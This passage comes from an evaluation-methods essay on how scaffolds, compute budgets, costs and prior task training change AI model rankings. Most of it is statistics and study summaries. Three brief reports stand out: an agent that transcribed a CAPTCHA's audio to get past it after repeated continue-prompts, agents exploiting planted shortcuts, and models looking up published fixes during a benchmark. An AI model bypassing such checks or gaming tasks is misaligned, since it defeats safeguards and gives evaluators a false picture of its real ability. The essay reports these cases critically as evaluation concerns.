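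Li and colleagues' scores for two models on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 show how this works:

| | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.14% | 30.16% | 43.65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.21% | 60.32% | 54.76% |
| Average | 53.17% | 45.24% | 49.21% |

In this table, the model effect is about −5.6 points for Claude and +5.6 for GPT, and the scaffold effect is +4.0 for OpenHands and −4.0 for PI. Adding these effects to the overall mean gives Claude an expected score of 49.2 − 5.6 + 4.0 = 47.6% in OpenHands. It scored 57.1%, so the interaction for Claude is +9.5 points in OpenHands and −9.5 in PI. For GPT, it is −9.5 in OpenHands and +9.5 in PI. The model effects alone put Claude 11.11 points behind GPT, and the interaction shifts that gap by 19.05 points, in Claude's favor in OpenHands and in GPT's favor in PI. Claude therefore leads by 7.94 points in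 OpenHands and trails by 30.16 points in PI.

Each of the four scores comes from a single run, so the 9.5 points include some run-to-run error. Only reruns can separate the two.

### Studies in which the ranking changed

The table above shows a small part of Li and colleagues' experiment. They ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks, and added Claude in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, and GPT in OpenAI's, Codex, for a total of 66 configurations. In the four shared scaffolds, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Opus 5 in ten of twelve comparisons. Claude won the other two, both in OpenHands.

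Starace (2026) published the design and predictions for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting any data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered 53 easier and 86 harder questions, three times each, in three scaffolds. ReAct has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. Planner-Actor-Rater has the same model plan, act and then judge the result. The third has the model write a complete plan before it acts.

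Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between scaffolds, 28 points, scoring 56% on the harder questions in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. A statistical test also found a clear interaction between model and scaffold. Starace had expected more capable models to depend less on the scaffold, but the most capable Anthropic model had the largest gap.

Two problems make the 28-point gap hard to interpret. First, ReAct had a web browser, while the other scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the gap combines the effects of different tools and different ways of organising the work. Second, 15 of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty were incomplete. All 15 involved Anthropic models, mostly because Anthropic's service returned an error code that the client software couldn't read. Opus's 84% excludes the runs with that fault. If they count as wrong, Opus scores 70% and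 the gap shrinks to 14 points. GPT-5.5 scored 78% in the same scaffold, so it ranks below Opus if those runs are excluded and above it if they count as wrong.

The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every run in both. On the harder questions, GPT-5.5 scored 77.9% to Gemini's 75.2% in Planner-Actor-Rater, but 82.2% to Gemini's 86.0% in the other. Both differences are small enough that chance may explain them. The gap between Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more. Switching from Planner-Actor-Rater to the other scaffold lowered Haiku's score from 42.6% to 22.5% and raised Gemini's by almost 11 points. Haiku was already far behind, so the switch widened the gap without changing the order.

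*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four models on 98 science tasks in two scaffolds made by other companies, Claude Code and Codex, and had a language model grade the results. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 47.0 in Claude Code and 32.9 in Codex, falling from second place to last. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 22.1 in Claude Code and 37.6 in Codex, rising from last place to a near tie for second. Kimi K3 came first in both.

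Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which has tested 18 models, many of them with both a general scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. Rankings stayed largely the same on SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, but changed substantially on most other benchmarks. Changing the scaffold helped some models and hurt others on GAIA, while the specialised scaffold consistently helped on ScienceAgentBench.

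### Why a scaffold suits some models better than others

Li and colleagues read the logs of matched runs to find out where the differences came from. Models started the repairs themselves in 180 of the 192 responses to failures that the researchers coded. The outcome usually depended on whether the scaffold passed information about the failure to the model in a form it could use.

OpenHands ends a run when a model keeps repeating the same failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the required text. In one task, Kimi K3 finished its design, then sent the malformed command four times, and OpenHands stopped it before it had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

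PI sets no time limit on commands, which left 34 runs stuck on a final command. This is less of a problem for GPT-6 Astra, which set its own limits on 56% to 67% of its commands in PI. PI also ends a run if a reply reaches the maximum length, whereas openJiuwen prompts the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra had its best results in PI on two of the three benchmarks, while Kimi K3 did best in openJiuwen on all three.

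Wang and colleagues found something similar on medical tasks, with five open models in five scaffolds. The share of runs that produced an answer differed by up to 54 points between scaffolds in the two domains where they measured it. When they compared scores on only the questions that a model had answered in every scaffold, the scores differed by just 2 to 6 points in eight of ten combinations of model and domain. Much of the apparent difference in medical skill came from how often the agent delivered an answer.

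They also built a scaffold with parts that they could switch off one at a time. Removing the plan that the scaffold showed at every step lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on browser tasks from 18% to about zero, but Qwen3.6 scored about 44% with or without the plan.

A scaffold can also raise a score through behaviour that a tester may not want. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out machines. In three scaffolds, the model stopped and asked the user to solve it. Two of those runs ended there and failed. The third scaffold, openJiuwen, automatically sent the model messages to continue. After two of these, the model transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, got through and completed the task. The benchmark counts this run as a success, but the failed runs may be closer to what a company would want from its agent.

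### Comparing a change of scaffold with a rerun

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, were more sceptical. They argued that a score difference between scaffolds means little until researchers know how much scores vary when they rerun the same setup. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks from the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and four of them attempted another 447.

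On the hard tasks, two runs of the same setup typically differed on about 13% of outcomes. Two runs with different scaffolds also differed on about 13%, and two runs with different models on about 26%. Scores change by less than these percentages because tasks that switch from fail to pass largely cancel out those that switch from pass to fail.

The larger set allows twelve comparisons between two scaffolds with the same model. In eight of them, the 90% interval for the difference in pass rate lay entirely within 5 points of zero. The four models ranked in the same order in all three scaffolds. A single run can easily mislead, however. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another, but in the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference.

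The exceptions involved particular pairings of model and scaffold. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. OpenCode does not prompt a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit, and 34 of its runs ended that way. All but one of those runs failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs.

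### Why the studies disagree

Chance explains part of the disagreement. If two runs of the same setup get different results on a share f of n tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(f/n). With Liu and Han's 13% for f and Terminal-Bench's 63 tasks, that is 4.5 points, or about three tasks. Claude's five-task lead over GPT in OpenHands could therefore be luck, but GPT's 19-task lead over Claude in PI is too large to be.

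The change in Claude's lead between the two scaffolds has a larger chance error, because it involves four runs instead of two:

standard deviation of the change = √(2f/n)

That comes to 6.4 points, or about four tasks, while the observed change was 24 tasks. So there is strong evidence for an interaction, but weaker evidence that Claude is really ahead in OpenHands. The 13% used in this calculation comes from other models and tasks, and Li and colleagues did not measure it for their own setups.

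The kind of task probably matters too. Repairing software mostly means reading files, editing text and running tests, which all three of Liu and Han's scaffolds handle well. Terminal-Bench 4 allows up to eight hours per task, which leaves more opportunities for a command to hang or a reply to be too long. Liu and Han did find similarly small differences on spreadsheet and data-analysis tasks, but they tested only one model on those.

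A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can also look like a scaffold effect. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Liu and Han also checked the unequal conditions in their own experiment one by one. For instance, when they raised OpenCode's length limit on the 73 tasks where the limit had ended a run, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146.

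Li and colleagues left most settings at their defaults, but they assembled the openJiuwen agent themselves and, on two benchmarks, had it remind the model how much time was left. They also counted broken connections to the model as failures, and these affected 25 of Kimi K3's 62 runs in PI on Terminal-Bench 4. Some of the interactions they found between models and scaffolds are therefore faults that a tester could repair. Someone who plans to use PI without modifying it should count a hung command as a failure, while someone comparing the models should treat it as a spurious failure, in METR's sense, and fix it.

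In all three studies that examined unfinished runs, large differences between scaffolds often came from runs that ended before the model had delivered its work. When most runs finish, the scaffold seems to matter much less.

Even small interactions between models and scaffolds can change the ranking of models with similar scores. In Liu and Han's results on the hard tasks, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each passed 47 of 90 attempts in Claude Code. HY4 led by 50 to 41 in mini-SWE-agent and trailed by 45 to 54 in OpenCode. These totals combine two runs, and this is only one of many pairs in the table.

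### How large the model and scaffold effects are

Wang and colleagues ran every pairing of model and scaffold three times, so they could estimate each source of variation separately. Averaged over four medical domains, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and run-to-run error for 18%. In the domain where success was rarest, run-to-run error accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model. Even with three runs, the best scaffold's lead over the next was clear in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and domain.

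*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each setup three times. It estimated that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times as large as the gap between the best and worst scaffold. Scaffolds could still affect rankings more than this ratio implies, because the paper's statistical model has no interaction term. It assumes that a scaffold adds the same amount to every model that uses it.

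The design also limits what the data can show about interactions between models and scaffolds. Every model ran in a common scaffold called Terminus-2, but Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI each ran only with their own company's models. The estimated benefit of Codex over Terminus-2 is therefore its benefit to GPT models, and the data don't show whether Claude would gain as much.

The ratio of 5.2 also depends on which models took part. They ranged from the tiny GPT-5 nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored an estimated 45 points higher. If we count only each company's strongest model, the gap was just 10.6 points, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst scaffolds. By the same estimates, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads GPT-5.4 by 10.6 points if both use Terminus-2, but by only 2.4 if each uses its own company's scaffold.

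In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested each of ten models with each of seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks, and calculated each pairing's interaction as Wang and colleagues did. For nine models, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B it was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first in six of the seven scaffolds, but rankings in the middle of the table were less stable. Kimi K3, for example, ranked ninth in Claude Code and tied for third in OpenCode.

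Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, a pattern Starace had predicted but did not find. The two studies used different tasks and scaffolds, so neither settles whether scaffolds will matter less as models improve.

Yao and colleagues ran each pairing only once, so the interactions they measured partly reflect chance, but they also tested whether the pattern held on new tasks. Choosing the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, instead of one scaffold for all, changed the average score on other tasks by no more than 0.14 points. It raised the share of tasks that the agents completed in full by about 2.6 points. This suggests that using a good general scaffold lowers most models' average scores only slightly, as long as the tester avoids bad pairings like Qwen and Goose.

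### Vendors' own scaffolds

A company can train its model inside its own scaffold and adjust each to suit the other. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that this helps explain Claude models' very good results in Claude Code on one benchmark, though their data can't confirm it. Liu and Han cite a study in which models tuned on one scaffold's runs lost up to 29 points in another, while the untuned models varied far less. Testing every model in the same scaffold might therefore put some at a disadvantage.

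Li and colleagues compared each vendor's scaffold with the best of the four others and found that it often lost. That comparison is somewhat harsh, because the best of four single runs is likely to include some good luck. Comparing it with the average of the four others as well gives a fuller picture:

| | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 68.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% |
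| Best of four other scaffolds | 65.4% | 53.1% | 57.1% |
| Average of four other scaffolds | 61.9% | 49.5% | 40.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63.7% | 56.3% | 55.6% |
| Best of four other scaffolds | 66.4% | 58.5% | 60.3% |
| Average of four other scaffolds | 64.3% | 54.5% | 54.0% |

Claude Code beat the average alternative scaffold by 5 to 8 points, while Codex was within 2 points of the average alternative each time. On TUA-Bench, a set of general command-line tasks, GPT leads when each model's score is averaged over the four shared scaffolds, but Claude leads when each model uses its own company's scaffold.

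Results for DeepSeek are mixed too. Of the four scaffolds, DeepSeek's own gave DeepSeek V4 Pro its lowest score on two of Li and colleagues' benchmarks and its highest on the third. In Liu and Han's experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's scaffold and between 19 and 23 in the others.

A vendor's scaffold might change a model's behaviour as well as its success rate. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often agents exploited shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. Moving from the vendor's scaffold to a shared one raised the rate by 4.7 points for GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but chance could explain both changes.

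### A design that can measure the interaction

The smallest design that can distinguish an interaction between model and scaffold from chance has two models, two scaffolds and at least two runs of all four pairings. Testing more scaffolds makes the result more general. A good selection would include each vendor's own scaffold and one or two from outside those vendors. Where possible, every model should run in every scaffold, including its rivals', because otherwise the tester can't tell whether a scaffold is good in general or just suits a particular model.

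The tester should first run a pilot on separate tasks and check the logs of runs that ended without an answer for missing time limits, low limits on reply length and lost connections. To compare models, the tester fixes these problems in every scaffold and then freezes the settings. To compare products, the tester leaves the scaffolds as users get them.

The pilot should also check what each model does with its tools. When Liu and Han first allowed web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published repair in 312 of 439 runs, and the Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Web access would have raised some models' scores far more than others', so Liu and Han discarded those scores and blocked the agents' web access.

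The number of tasks and runs determines how small an interaction the tester can detect. With R runs of each pairing, the chance error in the change of one model's lead over another is

√(2f/(nR))

If 13% of outcomes change between reruns, 200 tasks and two runs give a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. A change of 2 or 3 points would mean little, while a change of 10 would be hard to attribute to chance. The formula covers only run-to-run error. A different selection of tasks might also change the result, so once everything has been run twice, adding tasks usually helps more than adding runs.

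The published results should include each pairing's score and interaction, the difference between its reruns and the number of unfinished runs. If model A leads in every scaffold, readers can be fairly confident that its lead does not depend on which of them is used. If the order changes, the report should say which scaffold favours which model. To predict everyday performance, Gundlach and colleagues recommend that leaderboards use the scaffold that people actually use. To find each model's limit, they recommend the best of several scaffolds. In the second case, the tester should choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and score it on another, as with prompts.

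Testing five models in four scaffolds on 200 tasks, with two runs per task, takes 8,000 runs, about as many as Wang and colleagues did. A tester who can do only half as many could run each model in its vendor's scaffold and in one common scaffold, as Shi and colleagues did. That would at least show whether the ranking differs between the two approaches.

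## Matching thinking time, attempts and cost

Two models in the same scaffold can still use very different amounts of computation on a task. Researchers call the computation that a model uses while it works on a task test-time or inference computation, as opposed to the computation that went into training it. A tester can increase it in several ways:

- Longer reasoning lets the model write more intermediate text before it answers.
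- Repeated attempts start the model afresh on the same task.
- Voting takes the most common answer from several attempts, as Google did with Gemini Ultra's 32 reasoning chains in 2023.
- More agent steps let the model run more commands, check the results and revise its work.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes serial computation, which extends a single run so that the model can build on its earlier work, from parallel computation, which adds separate attempts. A model can use both. For example, when ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, one setting controlled the reasoning effort and another controlled the number of samples.

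### At least one success in several attempts

The usual score for repeated attempts, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, a tester runs the model n times on a task, where n is at least k, and counts c successes. The estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, there are 252 possible sets and 21 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. Plugging the observed 30% success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 gives 0.832, and this shortcut is too low on average.

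The tester has to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. Suppose a model always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Applying the formula to its overall success rate would suggest that it solves nearly every task within eight attempts, but it would still solve only 60%.

| How the tester scores the models | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 50% | 60% |
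| Eight attempts, and a checker picks out a correct answer | 99.6% | 60% |
| Eight attempts and a vote, if A's wrong answers all differ | 96.9% | 60% |
| Eight attempts and a vote, if A's wrong answer is always the same | 50% | 60% |
| All eight attempts must succeed | 0.4% | 60% |

B leads on one attempt, but A leads by almost 40 points on eight attempts if there is a way to identify the right answers, such as a program's tests or software that checks proofs. Voting, which picks the most common answer, needs no checker, but it helps A only if A's wrong answers differ from one another. B is the better choice for someone who needs the model to be right every time.

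Majority voting also stops helping sooner. In a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues, quoted by METR (2026), it levelled off after several hundred samples, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer kept growing as the number of samples increased by four orders of magnitude.

A model that can submit only one final answer must choose which answer to give. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models from UK AISI's tests submit up to 999 answers in one run. They left out multiple-choice questions because a model could try each option in turn. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, resubmission raised scores by 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was correct and by 9.3 points when it did not.

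Even the 9.3 points are an overestimate, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

### What to hold equal

Suppose that models A and B from the table above both take 200 seconds per attempt. A uses 10,000 tokens at $30 per million, or $0.30. B uses 30,000 tokens at $5 per million, or $0.15. If a checker is available, the winner depends on what the tester matches:

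| Matched quantity | Attempts by A | Attempts by B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 30,000 tokens | 3 | 1 | 87.5% | 60% |
| $0.30 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 200 seconds, with eight attempts at once | 8 | 8 | 99.6% | 60% |

Matching tokens favours models that write little, and matching dollars favours models with low prices. Matching attempts favours models that do a lot of work per attempt. A time limit favours models on fast hardware, but it hardly restricts someone who can pay for many attempts at once. Elapsed time is also hard to measure well. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) warn in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that their timings may not reflect normal use, because they ran so many agents at once that they sometimes hit providers' rate limits.

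Vendors don't define effort settings in a common unit, so two models at the same setting may not get the same amount of reasoning. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, "high" gave Anthropic's models 4,096 reasoning tokens, the default in the software used to connect to them. OpenAI does not disclose what its settings allow. McFadyen and colleagues ran Anthropic's models at "xhigh" and OpenAI's at "high", and allowed both up to 16,000 reasoning tokens each time the scaffold called the model.

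A higher effort setting doesn't always improve accuracy, either. When Kapoor and colleagues raised the effort, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. A tester who can afford it should therefore run each model at several settings and record how many tokens it uses at each.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists identical conditions among its principles, but it sets each reasoning model's output limit to the maximum its developer allows. This exception is sensible because a shared limit can cut off one model much more often than another.

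### Curves under tight limits

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four open models with seven limits on output length, from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The leader changed on all three benchmarks:

| Limit | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% | Llama 3.3 70B, 21.3% | Llama 3 8B, 7.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3% | Llama 3.3 70B, 40.9% |
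| 4,096 tokens | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% |

On GSM8K, the ranking clearly reverses, from Llama 3.3 well ahead at 256 tokens to GPT-OSS well ahead at 1,024. GPT-OSS's leads on the other two benchmarks at 4,096 tokens are small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the reversals reflect how briefly the models answer more than how well they reason. Even a 4,096-token limit cut off Qwen-3 32B on 59.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama 3.3. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS led overall at that limit, but Qwen-3 led on the questions that all four models finished. That comparison is also biased, because the questions that models finish tend to be easier.

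Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that models sometimes answered a question correctly under a lower limit but not under a higher one, which they attribute to overthinking. Some of these cases remained when they counted only completed answers. But a limit does not change what a model writes before reaching it, and they set the temperature to zero, so a completed answer should have stayed the same under any higher limit. Unless the models were told their limits, the changes in completed answers probably reflect variation between runs.

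METR points out that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and that testers would ideally tell models their budget and how the test is scored. Stopping one long run at several points is therefore not quite the same as giving a model several different budgets.

### Curves at millions of tokens

McFadyen and colleagues used far larger token budgets. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, and counted a model as still improving if its score was rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens when testing stopped. The fourth column below converts their average gains to the same scale, assuming scores grow steadily with each doubling of the budget.

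| Benchmark | Increase from typical budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase | Still improving at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 | Most newer models |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 | All six |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 | One or two |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 | Some |
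| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 | None |

The gain on Terminal-Bench was only 1.3 points, but the budget rose by only about a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain is close to the one on FrontierMath, which is uncertain because that test used just 12 problems. On UK AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Newer models generally scored higher at the largest budgets and tended to start succeeding at smaller ones. This makes crossings between generations less likely, though two particular models could still cross. In a separate UK AISI test of seven models on simulated cyberattacks, each generation beat its predecessor at fixed token budgets, and scores showed no sign of levelling off up to 100 million tokens. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that groups of models trained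 with more computation scored higher at every token budget, but group averages can hide crossings between individual models.

Changing the token budget may change the size of the gap between models without changing their ranking. UK AISI estimated models' time horizons on hacking tasks, using an 80% chance of success instead of METR's 50%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the strongest models from about 2 hours to 14. Older models gained less, so measured progress over the past year was about 60% faster at the larger budget.

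How a tester divides the token budget also affects the comparison. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each got a tenth of the tokens, counting a success if any run succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but it lowered the three newest models' scores on FrontierMath. Older models tended to benefit more from the split on every benchmark, so splitting tends to narrow the gap between generations.

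*AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (gu-log, 2026) reports that in Epoch AI's results, one model used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, and eight months later GPT-5.2 at low effort got the same score with 5 million. These results give only one point per model, so they don't show which model would lead with more tokens. Epoch has also tried very large budgets on MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch. UK AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on this benchmark and made progress that earlier models could not.

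### One budget, a whole curve or a cost frontier

A single matched budget is enough if the scores have levelled off, or if the reader will face the same limit. A limit can also keep a test hard enough to be informative. UK AISI capped its hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens, partly because models without the cap succeeded too often for their time horizons to be estimated. It acknowledged that the cap understated the models' abilities.

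A safety evaluator needs the curve, including whether it was still rising at the end, because if it was, the final score is only a lower bound. Many published results leave out the information needed to interpret them. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources of scores on their benchmarks, such as papers, model announcements and leaderboards, and found that 42 omitted the token budget and 34 omitted the number of runs per task.

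Buyers usually have to choose a model and a budget together, and a cost frontier is more useful for that. It plots score against cost and keeps the systems that give the best score for the money. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) included mixtures of agents when drawing the frontier. Suppose one agent scores 40% for $1 per task and another scores 60% for $5. Sending a random half of the tasks to each gives 50% for an average of $3, so a third agent that scores 48% for $3 is not on the frontier.

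The Holistic Agent Leaderboard applied this method to nine benchmarks. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of them, while the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven. On ScienceAgentBench, o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 30% at about five times the cost. Whether three points are worth the extra money depends on the buyer. Because the leaderboard tested at most two effort levels per model, it can't show where scores level off as effort increases.

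ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* connects each model's results at different effort levels with a line, and notes that these lines typically flatten as reasoning time increases. But when setups differ, a more expensive run can score lower. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold at maximum effort, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the provider adapter at the lower "high" setting, at a cost of $19,000. Both runs exceeded the leaderboard's limit, which is that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

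Comparing models' costs becomes more informative when their scores are close. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. A buyer might learn more from what each model costs to reach, say, 95% than from the scores themselves.

METR's note also describes a related measure, the cost of a pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. For model A in the example above, that is $0.30 / 0.5 = $0.60 on every task. For model B, it is $0.15 on the tasks it can solve and infinite on the others. If a checker is available, the cheapest plan is to try B once on every task and use A on the 40% that B fails. This solves every task at an average cost of $0.15 + 0.4 × $0.60 = $0.39, so the buyer is better off with both models than with either alone.

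### Whether prices measure computation

One objection to cost frontiers is that companies set prices for commercial reasons. They may sell below cost to win customers or charge extra for a popular model. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release. A test that had cost $100 would then cost $20, and o3 might join the frontier without any change in the model or its scores.

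Dollar costs help buyers compare models, but they apply only to the date of the prices and don't show which model uses computation more efficiently. Publishing token counts as well lets readers recalculate the costs when prices change. The choice between tokens and dollars can also change which models look good. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's frontier in three of eight benchmarks when the horizontal axis showed tokens, and in one when it showed dollars.

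Token counts are also an imperfect measure of computation. A large network generally does more computation per token than a small one, and companies divide text into tokens differently. A tester can run open models on the same hardware and measure processor time or energy, but outsiders can't do this for most commercial models.

List prices are a poor substitute for measured costs, even for buyers. DoiT, a consultancy, cites Artificial Analysis' measurements of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both cost $5 per million input tokens. Opus 5's output tokens were cheaper, at $25 per million against Sol's $30, but it cost $2.03 per task, against $1.04 for Sol.

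## Training every model on the task before testing

Two models with equally good prompts, scaffolds and budgets can still be unequally prepared for a test because of their earlier training. A model that has practised on thousands of multiple-choice questions may beat an equally knowledgeable one that has seen few. Task familiarity is how far a model's earlier training prepared it for the format and content of a test. Testers can't remove this preparation, but they can train every model on the same examples of the task before testing any of them.

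### Practice on the task and leaked answers

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, coined the phrase "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a benchmark's task during training. For example, the developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 put instruction data into pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of pretraining text partly by checking which mixtures raised benchmark scores. Choosing data this way can prepare a model for a test even if nobody adds practice questions.

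Unlike memorising leaked answers, practice on the task also helps with new questions, so keeping the test questions secret doesn't remove the advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this practice acceptable and doubt that anyone could police it. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained this way were better prepared, and the organisers didn't ban it afterwards, so it became a normal way to train.

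### Why newer models were ahead

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training to follow instructions. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers split them at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention training on test tasks at about that time. To compare the two groups at equal pretraining compute, they fitted the equation

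accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here, r is the score from guessing, C is the model's pretraining compute, c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing, and α is how fast scores rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards the two groups differed by only half a point on each benchmark, which could be due to chance. The older models had gained much more from the training, and some had risen from chance-level scores to well above chance. Models with more pretraining compute still scored higher, so the models hadn't all reached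 the same maximum score.

Two further experiments support the explanation. In one, the researchers used only older models and trained copies of them on the task data for a single pass. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, much like the lead of real newer models. After both groups received the full training, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on both benchmarks.

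The other experiment switched between two of the formats that HELM had compared on OpenBookQA. In MMLU, the prompt normally lists all the choices and the model answers with a letter, while in ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag each choice is normally presented separately.

| Benchmark and format | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after the same training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, choices listed | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
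| MMLU, each choice separately | 0.8 points | not reported |
| ARC-Challenge, choices listed | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| ARC-Challenge, each choice separately | 0.1 points | not reported |
| HellaSwag, choices listed | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| HellaSwag, each choice separately | 1.2 points | not reported |

The newer models were clearly ahead only when they had to pick an answer from a list. If they had known more, or had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats. Memorising the answer letters could explain the MMLU result, but is unlikely to explain the HellaSwag result, because testers don't usually present HellaSwag with letters. So the newer models' lead on MMLU probably came mostly from skill at multiple-choice questions.

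Whole model families can look better or worse for the same reason. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 beat Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of compute, and no Pythia model did better than guessing. After the extra training, scores in all three families rose with compute along nearly the same line.

All of these comparisons hold pretraining compute equal, which a customer has no reason to do. Llama 3 8B scores about as well as Llama 2 70B and took a similar amount of compute to pretrain, but it is far cheaper to run, so it is a real improvement for someone paying by the request.

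### The train-before-test procedure

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this correction into a general way of comparing models. They applied it to 61 models from six families, none larger than 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks in areas such as language, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. For each benchmark, they proceeded as follows:

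1. They divided the questions into training, validation and test sets, with at most 50,000, 1,000 and 10,000 questions respectively.
2. They trained each model on the training set for five passes. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones.
3. They repeated the training at three learning rates, which control how much the weights change at each step, and kept the version that did best on the validation set.
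4. For models already trained to follow instructions, they tried the data both with and without the model's chat format and again let the validation set decide.
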